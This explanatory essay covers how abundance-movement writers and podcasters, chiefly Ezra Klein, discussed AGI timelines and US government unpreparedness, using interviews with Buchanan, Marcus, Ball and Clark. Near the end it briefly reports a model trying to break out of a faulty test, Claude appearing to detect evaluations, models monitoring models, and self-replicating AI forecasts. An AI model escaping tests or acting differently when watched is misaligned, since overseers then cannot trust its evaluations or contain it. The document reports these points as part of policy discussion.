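# AGI timelines and government unpreparedness in abundance-aligned podcasts and columns

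## Who the abundance writers are and what they mean by AGI

Supporters of the abundance agenda in American politics want government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure and to do science. The agenda takes its name from *Abundance* (2025), a bestseller by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Two weeks before the book came out, Klein released an episode of his New York Times podcast titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). People in AI laboratories and former White House officials had been telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do almost any mental task a human can, would arrive within a couple of years, and that the country was not ready. Other supporters of the agenda, and several podcast hosts close to them, have since discussed both claims before large audiences.

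The agenda starts from Klein and Thompson's complaint that Democrats spent decades giving people money to buy housing, health care and education while paying little attention to whether anyone could supply more of these things. Where supply cannot grow, the money mostly raises prices. They put much of the blame on procedure. Congress passed environmental laws to stop the builders of the postwar decades from fouling air and water, and opponents of solar and nuclear projects now use the same laws to block them. Veto points, where an agency, a court or a neighbor can stop a project, accumulate without anyone deciding how many there should be. In *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Klein gave the example of a public toilet in San Francisco with an estimated cost of $1.7 million. At least seven agencies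 were involved, and the project also had to go through public comment periods and follow rules for grants and bids. Klein calls this "drift" because nobody asked for it.

The proposed remedy is a more capable state, though not necessarily a smaller one. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson*, Thompson credited Klein with the idea of "deregulating government itself", meaning that lawmakers should remove the rules that keep agencies from reaching their own goals. The book argues that government should pay for risky technologies that markets will neglect because the benefits are social. Klein told Cowen that he would also bring back in house much of the work that agencies now contract out, and let managers hire, fire and reorganize more freely. He conceded that the agenda "does not know what to do about the question of voice", the public's power to object. China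 built 23,000 miles of high-speed rail while California was failing to build 500, but China's government can override people who stand in the way.

### The writers, and the rule for including them

Many people now use the label. In January 2026 Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what* counted an annual conference with 15 organizations on its host committee, a bipartisan Build America Caucus in Congress and a loud opposition. Farrell, in *The Abundance Debate We’re Not Having*, even reads the original book less as a policy agenda than as a question, whether more supply could solve the country's problems. So the term "abundance-aligned" needs a rule. It covers writers, hosts and institutes that helped to found the agenda or publicly work for it, whatever they think about AI:

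- Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and host of The Ezra Klein Show, co-founded the news site Vox.
- Derek Thompson hosts the podcast Plain English and writes a newsletter under his own name. The book grew out of an essay he published in The Atlantic in January 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Abundance (Klein and Thompson book)*.
- Matthew Yglesias, another founder of Vox, writes the newsletter Slow Boring and has argued for more housing since long before the agenda had a name.
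- Noah Smith, an economist by training, writes the newsletter Noahpinion. In Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, a history of technology by two economists, he rejected their view that this is an age of blind techno-optimism: the internet, he wrote, is full of warnings about AI.
- Jennifer Pahlka founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments with software, and wrote *Recoding America*. She is a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that works on government reform.
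- The Argument is a magazine that Jerusalem Demsas, formerly of The Atlantic, founded in 2025. Its staff writer Kelsey Piper covered AI risk at Vox for years.

Hosts who share guests and topics with these people but don't campaign for the agenda are adjacent. They include Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers at length; Ross Douthat, a conservative Times columnist with his own podcast; and Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host Hard Fork, the Times technology podcast. Cowen is harder to classify. The introduction to *Abundance* names him and the Niskanen Center among people on the right who seek complementary reforms, and Niskanen has since adopted the cause. Cowen praised the book but, as he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Ezra Klein* (2025), used his interview to push Klein from a libertarian point of view, so he is a friendly outsider.

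### The basic terms

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House and Klein's guest in March 2025, defined AGI as a system "capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's approach, called this definition reasonable but then listed stricter requirements in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*. He says AGI must apply what it has learned to cases unlike its training data, reason reliably about abstractions, keep track of individuals without inventing facts about them, and understand complex sentences.

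Multiplication shows how the two thresholds differ. Marcus pointed to a test in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, could not reliably multiply numbers of about 20 digits. Hardly any human can do that unaided, so the failure would not count against a system under Buchanan's wording. Marcus does count it, because in his view people may make arithmetic errors but AGI "really shouldn't". Two people could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether it is AGI. The description of Klein's episode uses another threshold, requiring AGI to "beat humans" at almost any cognitive task.

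Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, preferred that term for what Buchanan expected. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Lee (2025) reported that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. Klein, describing the same interview, referred to AGI and to President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

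A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and a "short" one puts the date within a few years. Many short timelines lean on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. State capacity is a government's ability to achieve the policy goals it sets itself. (Cowen suggested to Klein that the best measure of it might be whether citizens will fight and die for their country. Klein replied that this predicts rather little about which societies do well.)

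### What the book says about AI

No chapter of *Abundance* is about AI. According to Gasarch's summary in *Notes on Abundance*, the five chapters cover housing, clean energy and infrastructure, how government works, science funding, and getting inventions into use.

AI appears on the third page, where the introduction imagines a morning in 2050. In this future, people finish a full week's work in a few days for the same pay. AI, labor rights and economic reforms have reduced poverty, and society shares the profits because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Some pages later, a list of things still to invent includes AI that adapts to children who learn differently, alongside nuclear fusion and treatments for terminal cancers. A discussion of another writer's vision of automated plenty includes a warning that the same technologies could speed up inequality "if they're not embedded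 in just policies and institutions".

In Chapter 1, Klein and Thompson use AI companies to argue that expensive housing shuts people out of the places where new ideas arise. They write that, outside China, the generative AI industry occupies a few square miles of the California coast, with London's DeepMind the one exception. Such a company could in theory work from Maui, since its servers are elsewhere anyway, but engineers want to be near other engineers.

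These passages contain no forecast of AGI. In the 2050 scene, people still have jobs and AI makes them more productive, a much milder prospect than the one Klein described on his podcast. The typeset pages are dated December 2024 and January 2025, so the text was complete before that episode. Critics disagreed about how much technology the book contains. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) found a "healthy dose of techno-optimism" in the opening scene and tied it to an attempt to reconcile progressives with Silicon Valley. Leyden (2025), in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, made the opposite complaint, that political reform would not be enough and that the movement was neglecting what AI could soon make cheap. The book is relevant to AGI mainly through its account of government, which a reader can accept without accepting anyone's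 timeline.

### How Klein changed his mind

Klein began as something of a skeptic. On January 6, 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he interviewed Marcus in The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023). Around that time he called much of language models' writing "surprisingly hollow". In extracts published in Bownds's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023), Klein drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech with no relationship to the truth. Klein worried that ChatGPT might drive the cost of bullshit to zero while accurate information stayed as expensive as before. He also challenged Marcus, who called ChatGPT the "king of pastiche", by asking whether people aren't kings of pastiche too.

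That April, Klein answered listeners' questions, and New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI, perhaps it will catalyze reflection* (2023) reproduced parts of his reply. He thought that a lot of knowledge work follows rules, like assembly-line work. He wondered whether AI might help people value their lives outside work, over 25 to 150 years rather than within ten. This guess was more about culture than technology, but it had none of the urgency of his comments in 2025.

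Klein gave his fullest statement of that year in a summer interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. He said he still had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI was coming anytime soon. Most of the conversation was about what Washington could do. He expected Congress to act only after something had gone wrong, such as a big scam or a failure of critical infrastructure, and told worried experts to have detailed proposals ready by then. He thought "We're going to slow you down" was a losing slogan, and that Congress could instead demand quality, such as by requiring companies to explain how their models reach their outputs, which the companies did not know how to do. He also wanted developers to bear more legal liability for foreseeable harm, just as a manufacturer is liable for a microwave that explodes but not for one that somebody uses as a club.

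He was doubtful about other ideas. He was far from convinced that auditors understood the models well enough to audit them. He thought licenses for large training runs might protect the biggest companies from competition. Nuclear inspection was workable because it involved a material that is hard to get and enrich, and he thought an international AI inspectorate would have no equivalent. He did favor heavy public spending on AI research, including safety, and government offices with "300 excellent AI experts". Such policies depend on personal contacts, and 80,000 Hours summarized his advice to the experts as moving to Washington and spending years building relationships there. Without such experts, he observed, policymakers were relying heavily on the people who build the systems.

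One remark from the interview matters more than the proposals: "Policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress curves." If AI improved at a moderate pace, which Klein thought more likely, new institutions could keep up. If it advanced steeply, government could do almost nothing "but hope for the best". In 2025 Klein still held his 2023 view of how fast government moves, but he had changed his estimate of how fast AI would progress.

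Klein presented the new estimate in March 2025 largely as other people's testimony. The episode's description includes the line "That's what people tell me," and those people are laboratory staff, researchers who follow their work and former officials. Marcus objected that, apart from this testimony and a good experience with OpenAI's Deep Research tool, Klein had hardly explained why he was convinced. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. His complaint that Klein gave few reasons is fair, and Klein's own 2023 remark about policymakers who rely on AI developers also applies to journalists.

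Klein was also more cautious in conversation than the episode's title suggests. Three days after it appeared, he recorded his interview with Cowen, who proposed layoffs as an early step in preparing the federal government for AGI. Klein replied that in most cases AI was not yet flexible enough to build into core government systems, and he doubted that a handful of people directing AI could run the Social Security Administration in 2027. When he accepted a hypothetical about 2028, he spoke of "something we're willing to call AGI", which doesn't specify what would qualify.

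As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI labs and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

### Main episodes and columns

- **January 6, 2023:** Klein interviews Marcus on The Ezra Klein Show.
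- **March 2023:** Klein interviews Piper, and speaks in favor of slowing AI down.
- **April 2023:** Klein answers listeners' questions about AI and work.
- **Summer 2023:** Klein discusses AI policy with 80,000 Hours.
- **March 4, 2025:** Klein releases his interview with Buchanan. Marcus publishes his reply the next day.
- **March 7, 2025:** Klein and Cowen record their conversation about abundance and AGI.
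- **March 14, 2025:** Lee's column on AGI and policymakers appears.
- **March 17, 2025:** Thompson interviews Klein about the book in *ABUNDANCE! With Ezra Klein* (2025), an episode of Plain English. *Abundance* goes on sale the next day.
- **March 28, 2025:** Cowen records Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025) with a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.
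- **April 2025:** Patel interviews Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast AI progress.
- **May 2025:** Douthat interviews Kokotajlo about the same scenario.
- **August 2025:** The Argument begins publication.
- **October 2025:** Klein interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

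## What former government officials told them

Klein opened *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* with the warnings he had been getting from people at AI labs and in government. They had once expected AGI in five to fifteen years. Now they expected it in two to three, during Trump's second term, because of the products the labs were releasing and what they saw at work. "And I think they're right," Klein added. By AGI they meant a system that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people. Klein said the country was not prepared, partly because nobody knew what preparing would involve.

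Klein's guest, Ben Buchanan, worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025 and coordinated the Biden administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Many Biden officials were calling Klein at the time to tell him about the great work they had done, but Buchanan seemed to want to warn people.

Klein gave three reasons for inviting Buchanan. First, Buchanan did not work for an AI lab, so no lab was paying him to say that AGI was near. Second, he had been at the center of AI policy, especially on national security and China. Third, a new administration had just taken over, and people in or around it, such as Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President Vance, held strong views on AI and would probably be in power when AGI came. The third reason made the subject timely, but only the first two gave listeners reason to believe Buchanan.

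### What Buchanan forecast

Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. After defining the term, he qualified this slightly, saying he did not know "that we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He still expected "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that would, in some cases, exceed human abilities whatever the discipline. When Klein asked whether he meant systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan added "or key parts of cognitively demanding jobs".

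These answers don't fit together perfectly, since AGI is a fair name for what will probably exist by January 2029 in one, but full AGI may not exist by then in the other. He was probably fairly confident that something close to AGI would exist by that date and unsure whether full AGI would. That is still a startling forecast from someone who had just left the White House, but it is weaker than the one in Klein's introduction. Its deadline is later, because Trump's term ends almost a year after Klein's three years do, and it requires less of the system. Buchanan attached no probability to any of it.

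Klein added evidence of his own. He had asked Deep Research for a paper on the tension between Madison's constitutional design and today's polarized national parties, and within minutes it produced one at least as good as the median of what his research teams had produced in days. People at firms that write a lot of code had also told him that machines would write most code by the end of 2025 or 2026, which has since happened at the leading AI labs.

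### His grounds

Buchanan knew that many people thought talk of AGI was corporate hype. He answered that in the White House, where he had no corporate interest, he saw "trend lines that looked very clear", but he did not tell Klein what the lines measured.

He was more specific in late 2025, when he spoke to Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as the "scaling laws" took shape, which describe how AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power. The strongest technical signal for him was a 2020 paper on these laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, gave him further evidence that large investments in computing would pay off. That summer he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States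 should shift its focus from data to computing power. He was already convinced when he entered the White House in 2021, though he said he could not have proved his view then.

The core of Buchanan's evidence was therefore public, and an important part of it came from people who went on to run an AI company. Neither fact makes it wrong, since other researchers can check a published regularity, and Buchanan said this one had held for five years. But a scaling law doesn't show when a model becomes able to do almost any cognitive task. To get from "models keep improving" to "something like AGI before 2029", Buchanan also had to judge how much improvement is enough, and he did not explain how he did so.

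Buchanan discussed one possible break in the trend, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 seemed to match the leading American systems with much less computing power. Buchanan said the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023. He thought its engineers were very good but were finding the same kind of efficiencies as American labs, and that a shortage of advanced chips still held them back. He saw no sign that "the fundamental scaling laws have broken".

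Officials had also heard about AGI directly from the labs. When Klein asked what the heads of the labs had wanted from the White House, Buchanan said they had never lobbied him much for particular policies. Their message, as he summed it up, was that AGI was "coming much sooner than you think" and that the government should make sure it was ready. The closest they came to a request was saying that they would need a lot of electricity and found it hard to get in the United States. Buchanan was partly rebutting the suspicion that the labs had asked for regulation to keep out competitors. He said that when the administration made the top few labs share their safety test results, they had not known the requirement was coming and not all of them were thrilled.

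His story raises a problem for the forecast, because Klein had stressed that the people who came to him were independent of each other. If a lab warns an official and both later warn a columnist, the columnist has heard the same evidence twice.

On readiness, Buchanan also said that AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had not funded. Nuclear weapons, space travel, radar, GPS, large-scale aviation, and the early internet and microprocessors had all depended on its money, even where private firms did the inventing. Because the department funded these technologies, it understood them and could influence their direction, which it could not do by default with AI.

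(He qualified the history a little with Schneider. Defense officials liked to remind him that they had paid for AI research in the 1980s. He meant the current models, which come almost entirely from private companies.)

Buchanan worried that foreign states could steal from the AI labs. He had spent four years working in a secure room where he could not bring his phone, but AI researchers had no such rules, and some discussed their techniques at San Francisco house parties. He also expected a dangerous transition in which AI made hacking easier before defenders caught up. He thought phones would probably be all right because Apple and Google update them regularly, but he worried more about older equipment, such as power systems and server mainframes that could be two decades old.

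### How much his word is worth

Buchanan claimed no secret knowledge, although the episode's title could lead a listener to expect it. The labs had given the government safety test results that outsiders did not have, but he cited nothing from them as a reason for his timeline. He also told Schneider that during basically his whole time in the White House, staff could not use these models on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Some keen subscribers may therefore have had more practice with the models at home than Buchanan, the president's special adviser, had at work.

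His testimony is much better evidence about the government. He knew first-hand what officials understood, what the labs told them and how slowly agencies acted. A reader who doubts his forecast still has good reason to believe that the White House had no worked-out plan for AGI, especially since saying so was unflattering to the administration he had served.

Klein's point about independence is weaker now, because Buchanan told Schneider that he did "some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies". The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also names him as an adviser to Anthropic. Buchanan did not say when he started this work, so Klein's description may well have been accurate in March 2025.

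Several of his former colleagues went further and took jobs at the company. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly of the National Economic Council. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence in government, adds two people from the security council and one from Homeland Security. Klein counted former White House officials and lab staff as separate groups of witnesses, but the two groups partly merged over 2025 and 2026. This doesn't show that anyone slanted their testimony, since people who think the labs are building the most important technology in the world will naturally want to work with one.

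### Gary Marcus's reply

In his reply, Marcus agreed with Klein that AGI would matter a great deal and liked much of what Buchanan said about security and civil rights, but he thought Klein was "dead wrong" about when AGI would arrive.

He also based his "almost zero chance" of AGI in two to three years on four missing abilities, the same ones he had listed in his first book, *The Algebraic Mind*, in 2001. In almost 25 years, he wrote, nobody had found a principled solution to any of them, despite half a trillion dollars of investment. He saw three possible futures. Researchers could solve everything at once, which he compared to a cartoon proof that includes the step "then a miracle occurs". They could solve some problems in the next two or three years and others later. Or AGI could be impossible. He thought the gradual path was by far the most plausible, and was confident that people would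 build AGI someday.

This is a reasonable case for longer timelines, but it does not justify "almost zero". The list applies to systems from both 2001 and 2025, although they differ enormously in what they can do. A model's errors might become rare enough to make it useful for nearly every cognitive task, even if nobody finds what Marcus would call a principled solution. His argument also assumes that the four problems must be solved separately. If they are symptoms of one weakness that shrinks as models improve, solving them together would not take a miracle.

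Marcus's complaint about balance is harder to answer. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had responded to the episode by urging leaders to treat near-term AGI as a real possibility. Marcus thought they already did, and cited Buchanan, Musk, the heads of several AI companies and three of Klein's colleagues at the Times. He thought the neglected possibility was that AGI would not arrive soon.

Marcus then listed evidence that Klein and Buchanan had never discussed. Press reports described delays and disappointment in OpenAI's Orion project, which the company had meant to be GPT-5 but eventually released as GPT-4.5, to mixed reviews. xAI's Grok 3 was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and also disappointed people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had acknowledged that AI had so far barely affected GDP, and both he and Andreessen had made comments suggesting that pure scaling was reaching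 diminishing returns. One tester told Marcus that Deep Research-style tools had failed every time he gave them something verifiable. Marcus also mentioned the industry's long record of broken promises, such as driverless cars.

The transcript supports him. Apart from DeepSeek, Klein and Buchanan discussed almost none of this, and Klein told his guest that he was "not coming at this as a skeptic". But the omitted evidence may not have been strong. Much of it concerned two or three models from one disappointing season, and by late 2025 Buchanan saw no sign of a slowdown.

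Marcus did credit Buchanan with some restraint. Near the end of the interview, Buchanan had called for "intellectual humility" and said that someone could see a transformative technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Marcus took this as gentle pushback against Klein's certainty. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan was uncertain about what government should do rather than about when AGI would come. Marcus conceded in an update that Klein might well be right, but he still wanted the advice about humility to apply more broadly.

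Klein's reading is better because he had just asked why nobody could explain what to do about something so big, and in the same answer Buchanan talked about drawing lines on a graph and concluding that "this is coming pretty soon". Marcus could have made his point with a passage from early in the interview that was plainly about timing, in which Buchanan doubted that the full thing would arrive within about four years.

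Marcus cared about the date because he believed policy depended on it. He argued that the case for chip export controls and the infrastructure build-out rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. If language models were the wrong path, the country would be wasting resources and neglecting alternatives such as his favored approach, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Buchanan disagreed about the export controls when he spoke to Schneider. Officials had justified them by what the chips could already do, including nuclear weapons modeling and codebreaking, and he thought the policy was sound even for people who didn't believe in AGI.

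### Both forecasts in December 2026

Twenty-one months after the interview, it is too early for a final judgment on either forecast. Klein's two years end in March 2027 and his three years in March 2028, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

AI can't yet do everything a person can do at a computer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly AI newsletter and takes very fast progress seriously, wrote in *AI #195* on November 19 that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. He added that "We also might not" see them. Arrival within a year would fall inside Klein's window. Buchanan's more modest forecast, of broad systems that sometimes exceed human abilities and can take over key parts of demanding jobs, already looks largely fulfilled.

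Marcus has not changed his position much. In September, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, revisited ten challenges for AI that he had set at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Ordinary people could meet some of the challenges, while others required exceptional ability, and he said AI had solved approximately zero of them. He said that models still made things up and could not write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. He mainly criticized Musk, who in 2024 had predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and was now promising superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. By November, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, was emphasizing money. He argued that training costs and price competition left little room for profit, and that reliability might not improve fast enough to justify the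 investment. These problems could hurt AI companies badly, and less investment might slow progress, but this is a different claim from the one he made against Klein.

One of his 2025 predictions has failed, at least in mathematics. He had written that AI was a "long, long, long way" from matching the originality of top human scientists and would not replace the best humans in a few years. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

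This makes "almost zero" look far too low, even though the system isn't an AGI by Marcus's definition. If March 2028 passes without AGI, that alone won't vindicate him, because it would also be consistent with a 25% chance.

### Dean Ball, from the Trump White House

A year after Buchanan, Dean Ball, a former official from the other party, gave a similar warning. Ball was a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from April to August 2025. The Hoover Institution describes him as the primary staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. Klein and Thompson both interviewed him in the second week of March 2026 or just before it. By then, the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over limits on the military use of Claude, and Ball was furious with the government.

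Ball gave Klein no date for AGI, but he said in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (Klein, 2026) that the models were "going to get much better, faster" and that the gap between public talk about AI and the reality had never been wider. Klein had played a clip of Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, saying that "in the long run" Congress should catch up with the technology. Ball said that this sounds like 10 or 15 years to people in Washington, but that Amodei meant about a year, or two to three years as the very long run.

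Ball's timeline is longer. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast also interviewed him, he thinks some form of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, will very likely arrive in under 20 years. This doesn't contradict Buchanan, since superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and "under 20 years" could mean five. But a legislator could accept Ball's 20-year limit and still feel no need to act this session.

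On readiness, Ball worried at greater length than Buchanan about how AI changes what government can do. He told Klein that modern government developed around particular technologies, such as cheap printing and telecommunications, and that many American laws are tolerable only because officials cannot enforce them uniformly. He recalled one intelligence agency that collected so much data each year that it would need eight million analysts to process it properly. Agencies can already buy commercial data on people's movements and online activity, and the law does not necessarily treat this as surveillance. They have lacked the staff to read it all, but AI could do that work without any change in the law. Ball expected existing institutions to "break in ways that we cannot quite predict".

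Klein had raised a version of this worry with Buchanan a year earlier, and Buchanan shared it. But Buchanan mostly feared that government would understand too little about AI and have too little influence over it, while Ball also feared what a government with AI could do to its citizens. Ball's point is uncomfortable for abundance writers, who generally want a more capable state. He wanted agencies to adopt AI, but he thought some uses called for severe restrictions.

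Ball told Thompson (2026), in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, that the Biden team had been racing toward some big model "after which everything is different", in an effort somewhat like the Manhattan Project. He said that he and others under Trump cared more about diffusion, the slow work of getting AI into firms and agencies and changing how people do their jobs.

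The contrast doesn't fully fit Buchanan, at least by late 2025. He told Schneider that building the best models was only part of the competition with China. The British and French had invented the tank, he said, but Germany worked out how to use it, and he was "deathly afraid" that the United States would repeat the British and French mistake with AI. He said he would never advise a country to bank its whole future on superintelligence. He also said that how good AI would get, and when, was one of the most important open questions, a less definite position than the one he had given Klein in March.

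Thompson took Ball's message to be that AI is "going somewhere fast" and that the American government is not prepared. Ball is a valuable witness on the government's conduct because he had seen agencies from the inside and was criticizing his own side, which did him some harm. But he gave Klein no more data on the speed of AI than Buchanan had. He was also on his way to a job in the industry. Later in 2026, he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a team at OpenAI to shape the company's policy on frontier AI.

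In the same conversation with Ball, Klein said he thought most people in the Trump administration saw AI as a fairly normal expansion of capabilities, while Anthropic believed it was building something different in kind. His remark undercuts the title of his 2025 episode. If Klein was right, some officials knew that AGI might be coming, but much of the government did not believe it.

### Jake Sullivan, and acting before the public does

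Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave his interviews on shows adjacent to the abundance-aligned podcasts. In August 2025 he spoke to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, in an episode titled *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, which 80,000 Hours later reposted. Sullivan sorted the risks and opportunities of AI into four groups: security, economics, society and existential questions. He wanted the United States to "compete like hell" with China while keeping enough guardrails to prevent a conflict, and he expected the rivalry to last because he thought no grand bargain could end it. His advice is about managing AI under uncertainty and adds little to the case for any particular AGI date.

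Ball and Buchanan disagree more directly about whether government should get ahead of events. Ball told 80,000 Hours that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding after the people have an impulse. Buchanan told Schneider that a core purpose of government is to manage extreme risks that nobody else has an incentive to address, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Ball's position works well if problems appear early enough to leave time to respond. It is harder to reconcile with his own interpretation of Amodei's "long run", which would give Congress about a year to notice the public's impulse and pass a law.

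## What AI developers told them

Officials such as Buchanan had learned much of what they knew about timelines from the AI labs. Klein and Thompson could question the labs directly, as Klein did in April 2024 when he interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that AI was improving exponentially. He guessed that models close to being able to copy themselves and survive without human help could arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Listeners had little to test this against, since the AI products of 2023 and 2024 were "talkers", a term Klein later borrowed from the venture capital firm Sequoia.

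In February 2026, Klein interviewed Jack Clark in The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, ran its policy work and writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. Klein began by saying that the years of always talking about the future were over. Companies were now selling coding agents, systems that take an instruction and work on it independently with software tools. An index of software companies' shares had fallen by 20%. Engineers who had long distrusted AI hype were telling Klein that they didn't see how their jobs could exist in a year or two.

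### Who writes Anthropic's code

Klein recalled Amodei saying, about a year earlier, that he wanted Claude to write 90% of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and asked whether that had happened. Clark answered that AI was writing "comfortably the majority". Claude had written almost all of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the engineer in charge of that product no longer wrote code himself. Clark thought the share could reach 99% by the end of 2026 "if things speed up really aggressively". He said the limit was often the company's own organization, not the model.

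Clark was in a position to know the figure but said only "comfortably the majority", which could mean 65% or 95%. Klein therefore never found out whether Anthropic had met the target. He asked instead why the company employed more software engineers than it had two years before. Clark agreed that it did, but said the mix was changing. He said experienced people with good judgment had become more valuable, while the value of junior ones was "a bit more dubious".

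Many of the engineers were now building tools to monitor the agents or clearing bottlenecks. For instance, people and other systems have to check new code before it joins the main program. Once Claude was producing far more code, this check became a bottleneck and Anthropic had to overhaul it. Clark explained the pattern with an economic theory called O-ring automation, in which a partly automated process can go only as fast as its slowest remaining step. People concentrate on that step and improve it until machines can take it over too, and then another step becomes the slowest.

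The same theory shows why the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's week and AI did all of it instantly, the other 60% would take as long as before, so the engineer could finish at most two-thirds more work. An AI company could therefore have AI write 99% of its code and still develop models less than twice as fast.

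Klein pressed Clark on productivity. He said his interviews don't work when his producers read the books and write him a report, because he has to do the reading himself. He worried that people with five agents running were mostly absorbing "B level reports". Clark replied that most people can do only two to four hours of creative work a day, and that he now gives Claude chores such as checking that every meeting in his calendar has a document attached. He also said that Claude Code took about ten minutes to make a predator-prey simulation better than one he had once written himself. He thought a skilled programmer would need several hours or even days to do the same.

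These anecdotes come from a man with a product to sell, though any customer could try what the second describes. Klein seems to have weighed them about right. He wrote in The Ezra Klein Show's notes for the episode that it "isn't clear yet" whether agents make people meaningfully more productive, but that the technology showed few signs of plateauing.

Klein asked Clark whether Anthropic was accumulating technical debt and security risks, since its engineers presumably understood the code less well than when they wrote it by hand. "Yes," Clark said. The company was building systems to monitor the agents, and when Klein asked whether models would end up monitoring other models at every level, Clark said, "Eventually, yes." He also admitted that a model stuck in a faulty test will sometimes try to break out of it, even though it knows it isn't supposed to.

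### Whether AI is improving itself

Klein pointed out that recursive self-improvement is the key step in almost every frightening story about superintelligence, and asked whether Clark was worried about it. Clark said it was happening "in a very peripheral way," with AI speeding up researchers and running some of their experiments. He thought it would be extremely important to know if Anthropic had fully closed the loop on AI improving itself, but the company needed to do more technical work before it could measure this. Better measurement was one of his two big projects for the year.

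Klein's best challenge was about incentives. He told Clark that everyone at the AI companies says they want to be cautious, yet speed is almost the only advantage they have over each other. Anthropic had just stopped OpenAI from using Claude Code, and Klein inferred that Anthropic thought the tool was speeding up its own work and didn't want to speed up a competitor's. He could be wrong, because companies also keep ordinary tools from their rivals, but his inference rests on something Anthropic did rather than on what Clark said about his calendar.

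Clark answered that outsiders, including parts of government, already tested whether models could help with biological weapons and hacking, and that most people would want some regulation of self-improving AI. Klein said it frustrated him that AI executives brought in regulation as a "very naive deus ex machina" when they knew that Congress had passed nothing major and that Washington was debating whether to override the states' AI laws. Clark pointed to a 2021 paper he wrote with Jess Whittlestone that urged governments to monitor AI development. Within two years, the United States and Britain had institutes that tested models. He said testing for biological weapons had gone from nothing to a regime people generally considered effective in "maybe two years, two and a half".

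That is a fair reply to someone who thinks government can never do this, but the timeline is less reassuring. If officials had started a comparable test for self-improvement on the day of the interview and worked just as fast, they would have finished between February and August 2028. Klein also doubted that the tests would be good enough, because far more money was going into making the models stronger and Claude sometimes seemed to detect when it was being tested.

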